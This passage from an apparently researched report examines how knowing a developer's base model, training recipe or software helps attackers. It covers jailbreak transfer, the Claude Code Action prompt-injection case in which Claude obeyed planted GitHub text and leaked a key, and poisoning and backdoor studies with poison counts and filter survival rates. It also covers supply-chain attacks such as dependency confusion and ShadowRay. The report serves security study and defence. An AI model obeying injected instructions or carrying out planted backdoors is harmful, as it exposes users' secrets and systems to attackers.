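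The researchers then followed the tutorials for three popular tools and attacked the models they had built, not any customer's model. When they retrained only the last layer, targeted attacks succeeded 96.5 per cent of the time for Google Cloud ML, 99.4 per cent for Microsoft's Cognitive Toolkit and 88.0 per cent for PyTorch. The attack also succeeded 87.4 per cent of the time against a PyTorch model after they retrained every layer. The researchers thought this was because the short, slow training had barely changed the weights. Retraining a whole model therefore protects it only if the weights move far enough from the public ones.

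Not every developer has enough data to retrain more layers. With 50 images per person instead of 90, a face model with two fewer frozen layers was right only 19.1 per cent of the time, compared with 97.7 per cent for the version that retrained only its last layer.

Wang and colleagues suggested three defences. The one that needs the fewest resources discards some of an image's pixels at random before the model processes it, repeats this three times and takes a majority vote. On faces, discarding about 40 per cent of the pixels reduced the success rate of targeted attacks from 92.6 to 30.3 per cent, but also cut accuracy on ordinary images from 98.6 to 91.4 per cent. The iris model's accuracy fell from 88 to 52 per cent with only 2 per cent of the pixels missing. An attacker who expects this defence can also prepare images that work despite it.

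The researchers' preferred defence retrains the whole model so that its internal values differ from the base model's. On faces, this reduced targeted success to 30.9 per cent, while accuracy fell only to 95.7 per cent. On irises, targeted success fell to 12.6 per cent and accuracy rose slightly. The defence also stopped the researchers' method from identifying the base model. Training the face model took two hours instead of a few minutes, which is manageable for an image classifier, but retraining a whole large language model would be a serious expense. Neither defence did much against untargeted attacks, which still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on faces and irises.

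Wang and colleagues' remaining suggestion was to build several models on different bases and combine their votes. They gave no measurements for it, and warned that an attacker might be able to prepare one image that works against all the models.

Later attacks needed even less information. *Headless Horseman* (2020) describes an attack that uses only the part of the target that turns an image into features, without knowing the target's categories. The attack lowered one image classifier's accuracy by more than 40 per cent. *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* also needs only the public base model. When a developer has frozen most of a public model, that model's name may therefore be the most useful thing an attacker can learn, and the developer's private data may matter much less.

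### Whether language models inherit weaknesses from their base

For a chatbot, the corresponding worry is a *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Someone who knows which open model a company started from can look for jailbreaks on that model in private, then try them on the company's version.

*Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) tests this on vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Images that jailbroke the base model often failed after full fine-tuning, which fits the low success rate Wang and colleagues had on flowers. But the researchers warn of a "deceptive sense of safety". They designed another attack that also uses only the public base model, and report that its images transfer well to privately fine-tuned versions. Reusing a jailbreak is therefore a poor test of whether a fine-tuned model has inherited a weakness,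 because an attacker who prepares for the fine-tuning may do much better.

*One Leak Away* (2025) similarly argues that exposing a pretrained text model increases the risk of jailbreaks in the models fine-tuned from it. If so, a thief who stole a company's private base model could use it to prepare attacks on all the products built on it.

Earlier training can make a model either weaker or stronger against attack. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) compares text classifiers trained on one dataset with classifiers that had first been trained on another. With the earlier training, the relative success rate of one attack method was about 25 per cent lower in one pairing and about 30 per cent higher in another. Across six pairings, the average change was only 0.2 per cent for that method and 2.2 per cent for a second. Both groups of classifiers faced the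 same attacks, so these figures do not measure how much an attacker gains from knowing a model's training history.

Language models thus plausibly inherit weaknesses from their base models, but the extent is less certain than for image classifiers with frozen layers. It probably depends on how much further training the developer has done. Cursor says further training accounted for most of the computing behind Composer 2, which is built on Kimi K2.5, so an attacker should expect many jailbreaks that work on Kimi K2.5 to fail on Composer 2. A company that fine-tunes an open model briefly on a few thousand examples has less reason to expect that protection.

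### Cylance, Proofpoint and Claude Code Action

Security researchers have used knowledge of how a system works to attack commercial products as well as laboratory models. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue includes two cases from 2019, both involving classifiers much simpler than today's language models.

The antivirus product Cylance PROTECT used machine learning to score files. Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, analysed its engine and model, according to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. They studied how it turned a file into features and found that it relied heavily on strings of text inside the file and had a strong bias in favour of one game.

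The researchers used these findings to choose text to add to malicious files, which changed the files' scores enough to avoid detection. They reported that this worked on all of the top ten malicious programs for May 2019 and on close to 90 per cent of a larger sample of 384. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers trick AI-based antivirus into accepting malicious files* explains that they did not have to alter the malicious code itself.

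In the FAIL model's terms, Ashkenazy and Zini knew the features and had all the leverage they needed, since anyone can add text to the end of a file. They got their knowledge from the product, which a company has to install on its customers' computers. PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection*, which reproduces the ATLAS record, classifies the case as an exercise.

Researchers at another company, Silent Break Security, had much less information when they studied Proofpoint's email filter. The filter wrote its scores into email headers, the technical data sent with each message. The researchers collected these scores and used them to train a copy of the filter's model, according to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*. From the copy, they learned what the filter scored favorably and wrote malicious emails that got past the live system. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities,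 links the work to a talk at the 2019 DerbyCon security conference.

An official vulnerability notice followed in March 2020. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) notes that the model is a spam-detection engine that customers commonly use together with another scoring service, so an email that the engine scored favorably might still have failed the other service's check. According to Intruder, the notice carries a low severity rating of 3.7 out of 10, but that rating counts only a limited loss of confidential information. It probably understates the problem because it ignores the malicious emails that an attacker could deliver afterwards.

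Skylight examined the product directly, and Silent Break learned from scores that Proofpoint had attached to ordinary emails, so neither team needed an insider or a stolen document. The cases show that knowledge of a commercial system's inner workings can be enough to defeat it, but they don't show what a thief could do with a recipe that an outsider could not reconstruct.

A more recent record in MITRE ATLAS involves a language model. Claude Code Action lets Anthropic's coding agent respond to comments and proposed changes on GitHub. Researchers analysed its code, and the deliberately obscured code of the agent software it uses, to locate its security boundaries. They found that one of the agent's tools ran in an isolated environment but its file-reading tool did not.

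They then wrote a message tailored to this product and placed it on GitHub where Claude would read it. In a laboratory set-up, Claude treated the message as instructions, used the unprotected tool and revealed a secret key for Anthropic's services. An attacker who assumed that the same isolation covered every tool would not have known which one to target.

The researchers used details about the software around the model, like those in the Claude Code source that Anthropic accidentally published. They learned nothing about Claude's training and did not need to.

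## Poisoning a training process whose data path is known

In the Claude Code Action test, researchers gave misleading text to a model that Anthropic had already trained. A poisoner instead puts text into the training data, so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. Most research on poisoning concerns *backdoors*. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a *trigger*, such as an unusual phrase, and then does what the attacker chose. A developer who tests the model without the trigger will probably not notice the backdoor.

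For the poisoning to work, the developer first has to collect the planted material, so a poisoner would want to know which websites, archives or suppliers the data comes from and when the developer copies them. The material then has to survive filtering and deduplication, so it helps to know the filter's rules and thresholds, and how similar two documents can be before the developer discards one. Finally, the effect has to outlast any later training, and whether it does depends on the order of the stages, their settings and the data used in each. A stolen recipe could supply all of this information, but some of it is public or easy to guess.

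### Expired websites and predictable snapshots

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could be sure of getting material into a dataset. Both depended on information that was already public.

One attack affected large collections of captioned images. Because of cost, privacy and copyright, maintainers often distribute only a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses are on domains that have expired. Anyone can buy such a domain and serve different images to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. The researchers call this *split-view poisoning* because the maintainer and later users see different content.

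The researchers estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of the images in either of two popular datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day of its release, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some domain names had expired in the meantime. They also bought some of the expired names to count how many people were still downloading the datasets. Over six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they served no images from those domains.

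To measure the effect, the researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model gave a chosen picture the label they wanted in 60 per cent of attempts. Attempts to get a picture flagged as unsafe succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

The other weakness was in the periodic snapshots of Wikipedia that training datasets use. Volunteers usually undo vandalism on the site within minutes, but a malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in it permanently. Wikipedia published the progress of each snapshot and copied articles in a fixed order, so the researchers could predict when the snapshot would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. They estimated that an attacker could have got malicious edits into 6.5 per cent of English articles, with estimates for other languages ranging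 from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent. The researchers made no edits themselves, and expected limits on editing and bans on internet addresses to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

After the researchers' warning, the maintainers of six datasets published *cryptographic hashes*, short fingerprints that change whenever a file changes. The most popular download tool can now check them, but the check also rejects harmless changes, such as a resized picture. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order or delaying each snapshot until editors had time to undo vandalism. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness.

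Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains in this way. They found one website that had changed hands and was serving different images, but the images were advertisements.

These attacks required no inside knowledge because the maintainers had published their lists. A closed developer's list of sources would be worth stealing because it would give an attacker the same kind of information, especially if it named small websites that the developer copies regularly. The list would be less useful to someone who plants material across the open web. Most of the pretraining data described in *Olmo 3* came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and an attacker could reasonably guess that other developers use it too.

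### How many poisoned documents a model needs

Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data. If an attacker has to control 0.1 per cent of the data, for example, the task gets harder as datasets grow, and the largest models should be the safest. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

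They trained models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens of text per weight, so larger models received more text, and they also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount. Each training set had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it, and they ran each combination three times, which made 72 models. The poison was meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

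The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens but only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's, because the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The attack's success therefore depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data.

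Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When the researchers taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger, they needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and leading models have far more than 13 billion weights, so the result does not show that 250 documents can make any model do anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes this objection for the case of teaching a leading model to leak data. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more poison.

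Work from 2026 supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed varies. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs intended to make a model with 4 billion weights secretly use a software tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and neither did runs where 750 made up 49 per cent of the data. Success was common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Clean data helped the attacker, because the model learned from it to behave normally when the trigger was absent.

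*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes an exception that depends on a training setting. A model learns from its data in *batches* and adjusts its weights after each one. The average number of poisoned examples in a batch is

batch size × poisoned examples / all examples

In these experiments, the poison taught a model to answer in German when speaking to someone called Michael. With 500 poisoned examples and batches of 128, adding clean data weakened the effect once batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example. With 1,500, adding clean data did not weaken it. Even among 400,000 clean examples, when batches averaged 0.48 poisoned examples (128 × 1,500 / 401,500), the model's best rate of German answers stayed within the same range, 42 to 62 per cent. The minimum of about 500 applies only to that batch size, so an attacker who knew the batch size could better judge how much poison to use.

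All these experiments planted a specific behaviour. An attacker who only wants to make a model worse in general may still have to poison a certain percentage of the training data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) analyses this general damage in terms of that percentage.

### Getting past the filters

The 250 documents in the pretraining experiment were already in the training data. An attacker who posts pages on the web has to plant more than that, because the developer will discard some:

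pages to plant = documents needed / share that survives

Suppose that 1 per cent of an attacker's pages pass the filter. The attacker has to plant 250 / 0.01 = 25,000 pages to get 250 through. If stolen filtering code lets the attacker write pages that pass half the time, 250 / 0.5 = 500 are enough. Both pass rates are invented for illustration, and the stolen code looks very valuable here because the chosen rates reduce the work by a factor of 50.

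Measured survival rates suggest a smaller saving. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a large public dataset whose developers kept 9.5 per cent of the documents they took from Common Crawl. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested web pages carrying planted comments against filters from Olmo 3's data pipeline. Of these pages, 28.8 per cent passed basic quality rules, 40.4 per cent passed language checks and 47.1 per cent passed a trained quality classifier. If each figure refers to the pages that reached that stage, about 5.5 per cent passed all three, and an attacker would have to plant roughly 4,600 pages for 250 to survive. Perfect knowledge of the filters could then reduce the number of pages needed by a factor of 18 at most, because the attacker would still have to plant 250 even if every page survived.

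Knowing which pipeline a developer uses also helps an attacker somewhat. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compares three public pipelines. Depending on the pipeline, 2.0 to 6.7 per cent of pages survived when they were generated by Nepenthes, a program that traps web crawlers in endless meaningless text. Among ordinary pages that passed a language check, 33.2 per cent survived one pipeline and 46.8 per cent survived another.

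In the same comparison, poisoned documents from two earlier attacks passed one widely used set of quality rules more often than the clean originals did. The poison had made short documents longer, or replaced brief refusals with fluent answers. Rules like these are designed to remove bad writing, so a poisoner who writes well may not need to see them. The details of a private filter built to detect poison would be more useful to a thief. None of these figures compares an attacker who knows the filter with one who does not, so they limit how large the benefit of knowing it could be but do not measure it.

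Deduplication mainly hinders an attacker who posts the same page many times. *Olmo 3* describes removing near-identical documents and then repeated passages within documents, which would eliminate most of 250 copies. In the test with planted comments, however, a deduplication filter did not affect whether the comments survived. The exact similarity threshold is therefore probably less useful to a thief than the list of sources.

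### Whether later training removes the effect

Souly and colleagues found that fine-tuning could undo their attack. They planted the switch to German in an existing model with 6.9 billion weights, and the backdoor almost stopped working after they fine-tuned the model to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 corrective examples reduced the attack's success to below 30 per cent. But the researchers chose the examples to correct the kind of behaviour they had planted. A developer who does not know that a backdoor exists may not include the right ones.

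Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous behaviour, a backdoor meant to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of a 100-billion-token dataset and trained models with up to 4 billion weights on it. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a user's computer, and found that the backdoor survived.

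One trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's request without the attacker doing anything. After fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of test prompts, compared with 10.5 per cent when the trigger was a rare string of characters. The rates for a single attempt would be lower. Unpoisoned models never issued the command.

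In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, 200 times less poison, the rare string worked on only 1.4 per cent of prompts. The gibberish attack needed just a tenth as many documents, so teaching a model to do something complicated probably takes considerably more poison.

Hu and colleagues assumed that the attacker did not know the model's architecture, its data mixture or the developer's conversation format. The 92.7 per cent result came from documents that stated the planted rule in ordinary prose. Documents written as sample conversations, in formats the developer did not use, achieved only 3.2 per cent. An attacker who had stolen the correct format might have done better with conversations, but the researchers did not test this, and the prose documents worked without it. They also put the poison directly into the training data, skipping the collection and filtering that a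 real attacker would have to get past.

Poison in fine-tuning data may be easier to remove. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered 90 (2 per cent) of 4,500 examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. This made the model comply with such requests more than 90 per cent of the time when the trigger was present. Subsequent training on clean data about people's preferences reduced that rate almost to zero.

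The attack came back when the researchers poisoned the preference data as well. In their smallest model, it worked almost every time after they altered about 22 fine-tuning examples and no more than 1 per cent of the preference pairs. Poisoning the preference data alone required altering 2 per cent of the pairs. When they used a separate model, trained on people's preferences, to score the main model's answers, neither kind of poison had much effect on its own, but the two together worked. An attacker who knew the order of the stages and which contractors supplied each one could plan such a combination, while someone who knew of only one stage might give up with the attack half complete.

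The percentages from these experiments are not a safe guide to other systems. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports an attack that poisoned 10 per cent of preference pairs, five times the share that had been enough for Sanderson and colleagues. It succeeded only 30 per cent of the time on one model and 7 per cent on another. Both models had learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned pairs, but they often did not produce such answers to new prompts.

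Some attackers could also design a backdoor to survive later fine-tuning. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes a method called P-Trojan, which chooses a trigger so that learning the backdoor and learning ordinary tasks change the model in similar directions. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tests P-Trojan through two later rounds of fine-tuning that the attacker can neither control nor predict. But calculating the trigger requires the model itself, which a thief with only the recipe does not have.

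### What a stolen recipe adds

Earlier research on images suggests that knowing the target matters much more. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, repeated four well-known attacks on image classifiers, changing one part of the set-up at a time. Under conditions close to the original experiments, the attacks succeeded 69 to 92 per cent of the time. When the victim used a different standard training algorithm and randomly flipped and cropped its images, one attack's success rate fell from 92 to 51 per cent and another's from 88 to 19 per cent. Changing the architecture reduced a third attack's rate from 69 to 18 per cent. These are all ordinary choices that a training recipe would record.

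The researchers also compared attackers who had the victim's base model with attackers who had to prepare their poison on a different one. The victim froze the base model and trained only a final layer on the poisoned data. The table gives the attacks' success rates on two sets of images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, base model known | CIFAR-10, unknown | TinyImageNet, base model known | TinyImageNet, unknown |
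|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope | 85.0% | 8.5% | 100.0% | 10.5% |
| Convex Polytope | 33.0% | 7.0% | 14.0% | 1.0% |
| Feature Collision | 22.0% | 7.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | 10.0% | 9.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Clean Label Backdoor | 5.0% | 6.5% | 3.0% | 1.0% |

Knowing the base model raised the strongest attack's success rate about tenfold. But the attacker had the model's weights, which a recipe doesn't include. A thief with only the recipe would get results closer to those in the "unknown" columns, unless the developer had built on a public model.

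These results are compatible with the finding that 250 documents poisoned models of every size tested, because the attackers faced different problems. Schwarzschild and colleagues studied poisoned images that had to look innocent. Each kept its correct label and changed only slightly, so the attack relied on how a particular network processes images. The 250 documents in the gibberish experiment showed the planted behaviour openly, so a model could learn it by ordinary training. A stolen recipe is therefore probably most useful when someone will inspect the data.

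Training settings such as the *learning rate*, which determines how much a model changes after each batch, can affect how well poison works even when it is not disguised. Souly and colleagues needed 20 poisoned examples for GPT-3.5 Turbo at the highest learning rate they tried and 90 at the lowest. The position of the poison also mattered. In another model, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poison almost erased its effect, while poison at the very end had little effect if the learning rate had fallen by then.

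An attacker who does not know these settings can often compensate by planting several times as much poisoned data. This may be easy on the open web, so knowing the settings would save some effort there but would rarely decide whether the attack worked. A fine-tuning dataset may contain only a few thousand examples, and people are more likely to read them, so 90 bad examples are easier to notice there than 20. Knowing the settings is therefore more useful to an attacker who reaches the data through a supplier.

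A thief could also use the recipe to test the attack on a small model first. The gibberish attack needed about the same number of documents at every model size, which suggests that the test could be informative. But it might also mislead. The command-running backdoor worked on 13.1 per cent of prompts in a model with 600 million weights and 92.7 per cent in one with 4 billion, so an attacker who tested only the small model would have underestimated it. No one is publicly known to have used a stolen recipe to poison a developer's next model.

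## Attacks on the software that trains and serves the model

An intruder who gets into the machines that run the training can act at once, whereas someone who poisons training data has to wait for the developer to collect it and train on it. The intruder could steal more, such as the weights or the rest of the recipe. They could also sabotage a training run by altering it, or disrupt the service by taking over the machines or shutting them down.

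Stolen source code makes such a break-in easier to plan because it contains the mistakes an intruder could exploit. Configuration files show which programs a developer runs, in which versions and on which machines, so an intruder can look up known flaws in those versions. Internal names can also help an intruder because some of them determine which software a computer fetches and installs.

The leaked source code of Claude Code included a defence against distillation, according to The Hacker News (2026). The defence adds descriptions of fake tools to spoil the data of competitors who copy the assistant's outputs. A competitor who has read the code knows what to remove. Straiker, an AI security company with a commercial interest in the subject, predicted that attackers could also study how the assistant condenses long sessions and write malicious instructions that survive the process.

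An intruder who can read code, as Hacktron could at OpenAI, may not be able to change it. Plumb explains that GitHub's read permissions cover a whole repository rather than parts of it, and that its rules on changes do not limit what an account can see. An intruder with an ordinary employee's account may therefore be able to read a lot of code but change very little. The intruder might still get the company's computers to run outside code that no colleague reviews.

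### Dependency confusion

Most programs rely on *packages*, ready-made pieces of code that a package manager downloads and installs. Many packages come from public registries where anyone can publish, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Large companies also write private packages for their own use. If an outsider publishes a package under the same name as a private one, the package manager may install the outsider's version because it appears to be the latest. This attack is called *dependency confusion*. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, it begins when attackers identify a company's internal package names.

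The security researcher Alex Birsan showed in 2021 how much an outsider could do with these names, according to PortSwigger's *Bug hunter rewarded with $130k payout for ‘dependency confusion’ vulnerability*. He got the idea from an internal PayPal file a friend had shared, which listed the packages a program needed, including some that did not exist on npm. Birsan published packages under private names he had found on GitHub, package-hosting sites and forums. When a company's computer installed one, the package sent him basic information about the machine, without any action by an employee.

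The method worked at more than 35 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, PayPal, Shopify, Netflix, Yelp, Tesla and Uber. Most had over 1,000 employees, probably because large organisations use more internal packages. Birsan earned at least $130,000 in rewards, including $40,000 from Microsoft.

Birsan called the method "nearly sure-fire", but PortSwigger gives no figure for how many companies he tried, so his success rate is hard to judge. His results show that a package name could be enough for an attack, without a password or most of the code that used the package. He collected only basic information, but he wrote that an attacker could have run any code and possibly added backdoors to a company's software while it was being built. At an AI developer, someone who controlled the machine that builds the training software could sabotage a training run without submitting a change for review.

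Companies can prevent this attack by stopping outsiders' packages from replacing private ones. Microsoft advised companies to make their private package names unavailable on public registries, or to fetch all packages through a single source that safely combines public and private ones. Microsoft (2021) also describes a protection in its own package service that blocks outside versions unless the customer allows them. On npm, a company can use a *scope*, a prefix under which only people with its permission can publish. GitHub's *Avoiding npm substitution attacks* (2021) explains that scopes stop this attack but not others, and that renaming many existing packages may be a big job. Once a company has renamed its packages under a scope, a thief can no longer use a list of their names for this attack.

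The Claude Code leak exposed some of Anthropic's internal package names, and someone soon registered five of them on npm with empty packages. Anthropic appears to have done this itself to keep attackers from using the names, according to The Hacker News's update of 3 April. The Hacker News had first attributed the registrations to attackers, and the security researcher Clément Dumas had warned that the owner could add malicious code later.

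Criminals did exploit the leak, but in a simpler way, and their victims were curious outsiders rather than Anthropic. They offered copies of the leaked code that installed data-stealing software on the computers of people who downloaded them.

In June 2026 a package called "anthropic-internal-tools" appeared on npm. It was labeled a demonstration of dependency confusion, but it also collected cloud credentials from any computer that installed it and sent them to an outside address, according to *MAL-2026-6551* (2026), an entry in OSV's public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages. The name may have been a guess. The entry contains no evidence that Anthropic uses a package with that name or that any of its computers installed this one.

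### The PyTorch compromise of December 2022

PyTorch is a free library that many AI developers use to build and train models. Its maintainers offer a stable version and a *nightly* version with the newest changes. In December 2022, the nightly version for Linux relied on a package called torchtriton, which the maintainers kept on their own server. Someone published a malicious package with the same name on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The standard Python installer, pip, gave PyPI priority, so people who used it to install the Linux nightly version between 25 and 30 December received the malicious package, according to PyTorch.

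When a program loaded the package, the package sent out the user's login keys, up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder and information about the computer. Programs did not load it by default, so some people who installed it may have lost nothing. The stable version of PyTorch was unaffected. The PyTorch team did not say how many computers had sent out data.

The malicious program took only files smaller than 100 kilobytes. This would have excluded the weights of almost any useful language model, but many training scripts and configuration files are small enough. The program could therefore have stolen parts of a training recipe more easily than a finished model, whether or not its creator intended this. The cloud-security company Wiz (2022) reported that the creator denied malicious intent and said they had deleted the data. The people affected had no obvious way to check this.

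PyTorch's maintainers switched to a package with a different name and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat. The attacker did not have to steal the original package's name because PyTorch's code is public. An attacker targeting a closed developer would more likely need a leak or an insider to learn such a name.

### Attacks on Ray clusters

Training a large model takes many computers, and developers use software to divide the work among them. Ray is a free program that does this for training, fine-tuning and serving models. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, has named Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among the program's users. Users submit code for Ray to run on a group of computers, called a *cluster*. For years Ray did not check who submitted the code, so anyone who could reach a cluster's control panel over the network could run code on its computers.

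In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been doing this for at least seven months, in a campaign it called ShadowRay. Oligo's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* describes hundreds of affected clusters, each made up of many computers. Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) gives a much lower figure, 315 affected hosts worldwide. Censys scans the internet, so it may have counted only the one computer in each cluster that outsiders could see. The figures would then be compatible, but they would mean that attackers had reached a large share of the exposed clusters. Oligo sells protection against such attacks and did not name the victims. MITRE's *ShadowRay* lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharmaceuticals among the affected sectors, but relies on security researchers' accounts for this.

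The attackers mostly used the clusters to mine cryptocurrency, but Oligo found that they could also have taken login details for databases and cloud services, as well as access tokens for Slack, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Some of the Hugging Face tokens would have let an attacker replace a company's models with altered versions. Oligo also saw evidence that the attackers had stolen encrypted passwords.

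A second campaign, by different attackers, was under way in November 2025. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports that more than 230,000 Ray servers were by then reachable from the internet. Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only some of these as vulnerable or compromised, and others were decoys that security researchers use to attract attackers. The attackers took over at least one very large cluster, whose computers would have cost more than $3 million a year to rent.

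The attackers stole database passwords, and on one server they could reach a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz describe the archive as everything the company had done for several years. They say it was exposed, but they don't say that anyone copied it. Such an archive could contain a complete training recipe and the code needed to plan a tailored attack.

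Both campaigns disrupted their victims' work by taking computing power from it. In 2025 rival groups also fought over the same clusters, shutting down each other's mining programs and often the owners' work. Some groups used the clusters to attack websites elsewhere by overloading them.

Sabotage of a training run was possible, but neither report describes a case. Oligo says only that the 2024 attackers could have altered models during training, which cryptocurrency miners have no obvious reason to do. A developer might not notice such changes for a long time, whereas a stopped run is easy to notice and the developer can usually restart it from the last checkpoint.

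The attackers could find exposed clusters by scanning the internet, so they did not need inside knowledge. Stolen configuration files would be more useful against a cluster that is visible only inside a company's network. An intruder already inside that network could use the files to find the cluster and, if it did not check users' identities, run code on it.

### The dispute over whether Ray had a flaw

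Researchers reported five problems with Ray in 2023. Anyscale fixed four but did not accept that the fifth, the missing identity check, was a vulnerability. It argued that running submitted code is what Ray is for, and Ray's documentation tells users to run it only in a strictly controlled network. The public catalogue of vulnerabilities listed the problem as disputed. According to Oligo Security, many scanning tools ignore disputed entries, so companies did not know they were at risk. Oligo also says an official installation guide encouraged users to expose the control panel.

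Anyscale's position is a reasonable description of how Ray should be used, since software that runs other people's code is unsafe wherever strangers can reach it. But many users evidently missed or ignored the warning. After Oligo reported the attacks, Anyscale released a tool that lets users check whether their clusters are exposed.

The developers later added the missing check. According to Ray's documentation, users could turn on authentication from version 2.52, and version 2.61 turns it on by default for every cluster. Someone reported version 2.52 as insecure because authentication was still off by default, but the authority that had catalogued the report withdrew it. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) explains that this was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model. Ray now works much as its critics wanted, but Anyscale has not conceded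 the argument, and OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) still marked the original problem as disputed in October 2026.

### A flaw copied between model-serving programs

Other programs run a finished model and send its answers to users. *ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) describes a serious flaw that several of these programs shared. They accepted data over the network without checking who had sent it, and loaded it with a Python tool called pickle. Pickle data can contain instructions that the computer carries out while loading it, so anyone who could send data to one of these programs might be able to take control of the computer running it.

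Lumelsky first noticed the problem in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then found nearly identical code in other projects. Developers had copied it from one to another, sometimes line for line. The affected file in SGLang begins with a note that it was adapted from vLLM, which also had the flaw.

| Program | Response, as of November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Fixed in October 2024 |
| vLLM | Fixed in May 2025 |
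| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | Fixed in May 2025 |
| Modular's Max Server | Fixed in June 2025 |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research program | Not fixed |

Lumelsky demonstrated attacks on the NVIDIA and Modular programs but did not report any by criminals. He also found thousands of exposed network connections of the type these programs use. Only some clearly belonged to systems serving models, so the total is a poor estimate of how many were vulnerable.

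An attacker who learned from a stolen configuration file that a company used SGLang would know which flaw to try first. Stolen source code might be even more useful, because it could reveal that the company had copied the flawed code into its private software. Fixing SGLang would not have fixed that copy, and outsiders would have had no easy way of knowing the flaw was there.

### Whether AI makes stolen code easier to exploit

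One person reading 500 lines an hour, a rate assumed here for illustration, would need over 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, to read the leaked source of Claude Code. RAND's second-weakest class of attacker, the professional opportunist, has only several weeks for an entire operation. Erik Avakian, a former head of information security for Pennsylvania, told Plumb that coding agents can navigate code much faster than a person searching it by hand. If he is right, code on this scale may now be useful to a thief with far fewer resources.

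AI systems can also turn a flaw into a working attack. When Hacktron's researchers were preparing to break into OpenAI's forum, they set up a similar forum for practice, and Claude gained control of it in four hours. This is good evidence of what AI can do for skilled people, though the researchers still did some of the work by hand.

Evidence about criminals is weaker. Lumelsky and Elbaz concluded that a language model had probably written much of the code used in the 2025 attacks on Ray, because the code contained unnecessary comments and explanations. The attackers exploited a flaw that had been public for two years and started from demonstration code they had found online. AI probably saved them time, but they may not have needed it to break in.

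None of these attacks began with stolen private code, so they do not show how much that code would help an attacker. AI could make stolen code more valuable by reducing the work of reading it. But if AI systems become good enough at finding flaws without the code, attackers will have less need to steal it.

Developers can also use AI to search their own code for flaws, and unlike attackers, they already have the code. They can fix flaws in their own software immediately, but when a flaw is in an outside program like SGLang, they may have to wait for its maintainers to fix it or repair it themselves. Until then, an attacker who knows which version they are running can exploit the flaw.

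## Whether safeguards should depend on secrecy

A developer waiting for SGLang's maintainers to fix a flaw is safer if attackers do not know that it runs SGLang. Security engineers call this *security by obscurity*, and most think it unwise to rely on it. If they are right, a developer should design its safeguards to keep working even after someone has stolen the plans for them. The developer may still want to hide its training recipe from competitors for commercial reasons.

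### Kerckhoffs's principle

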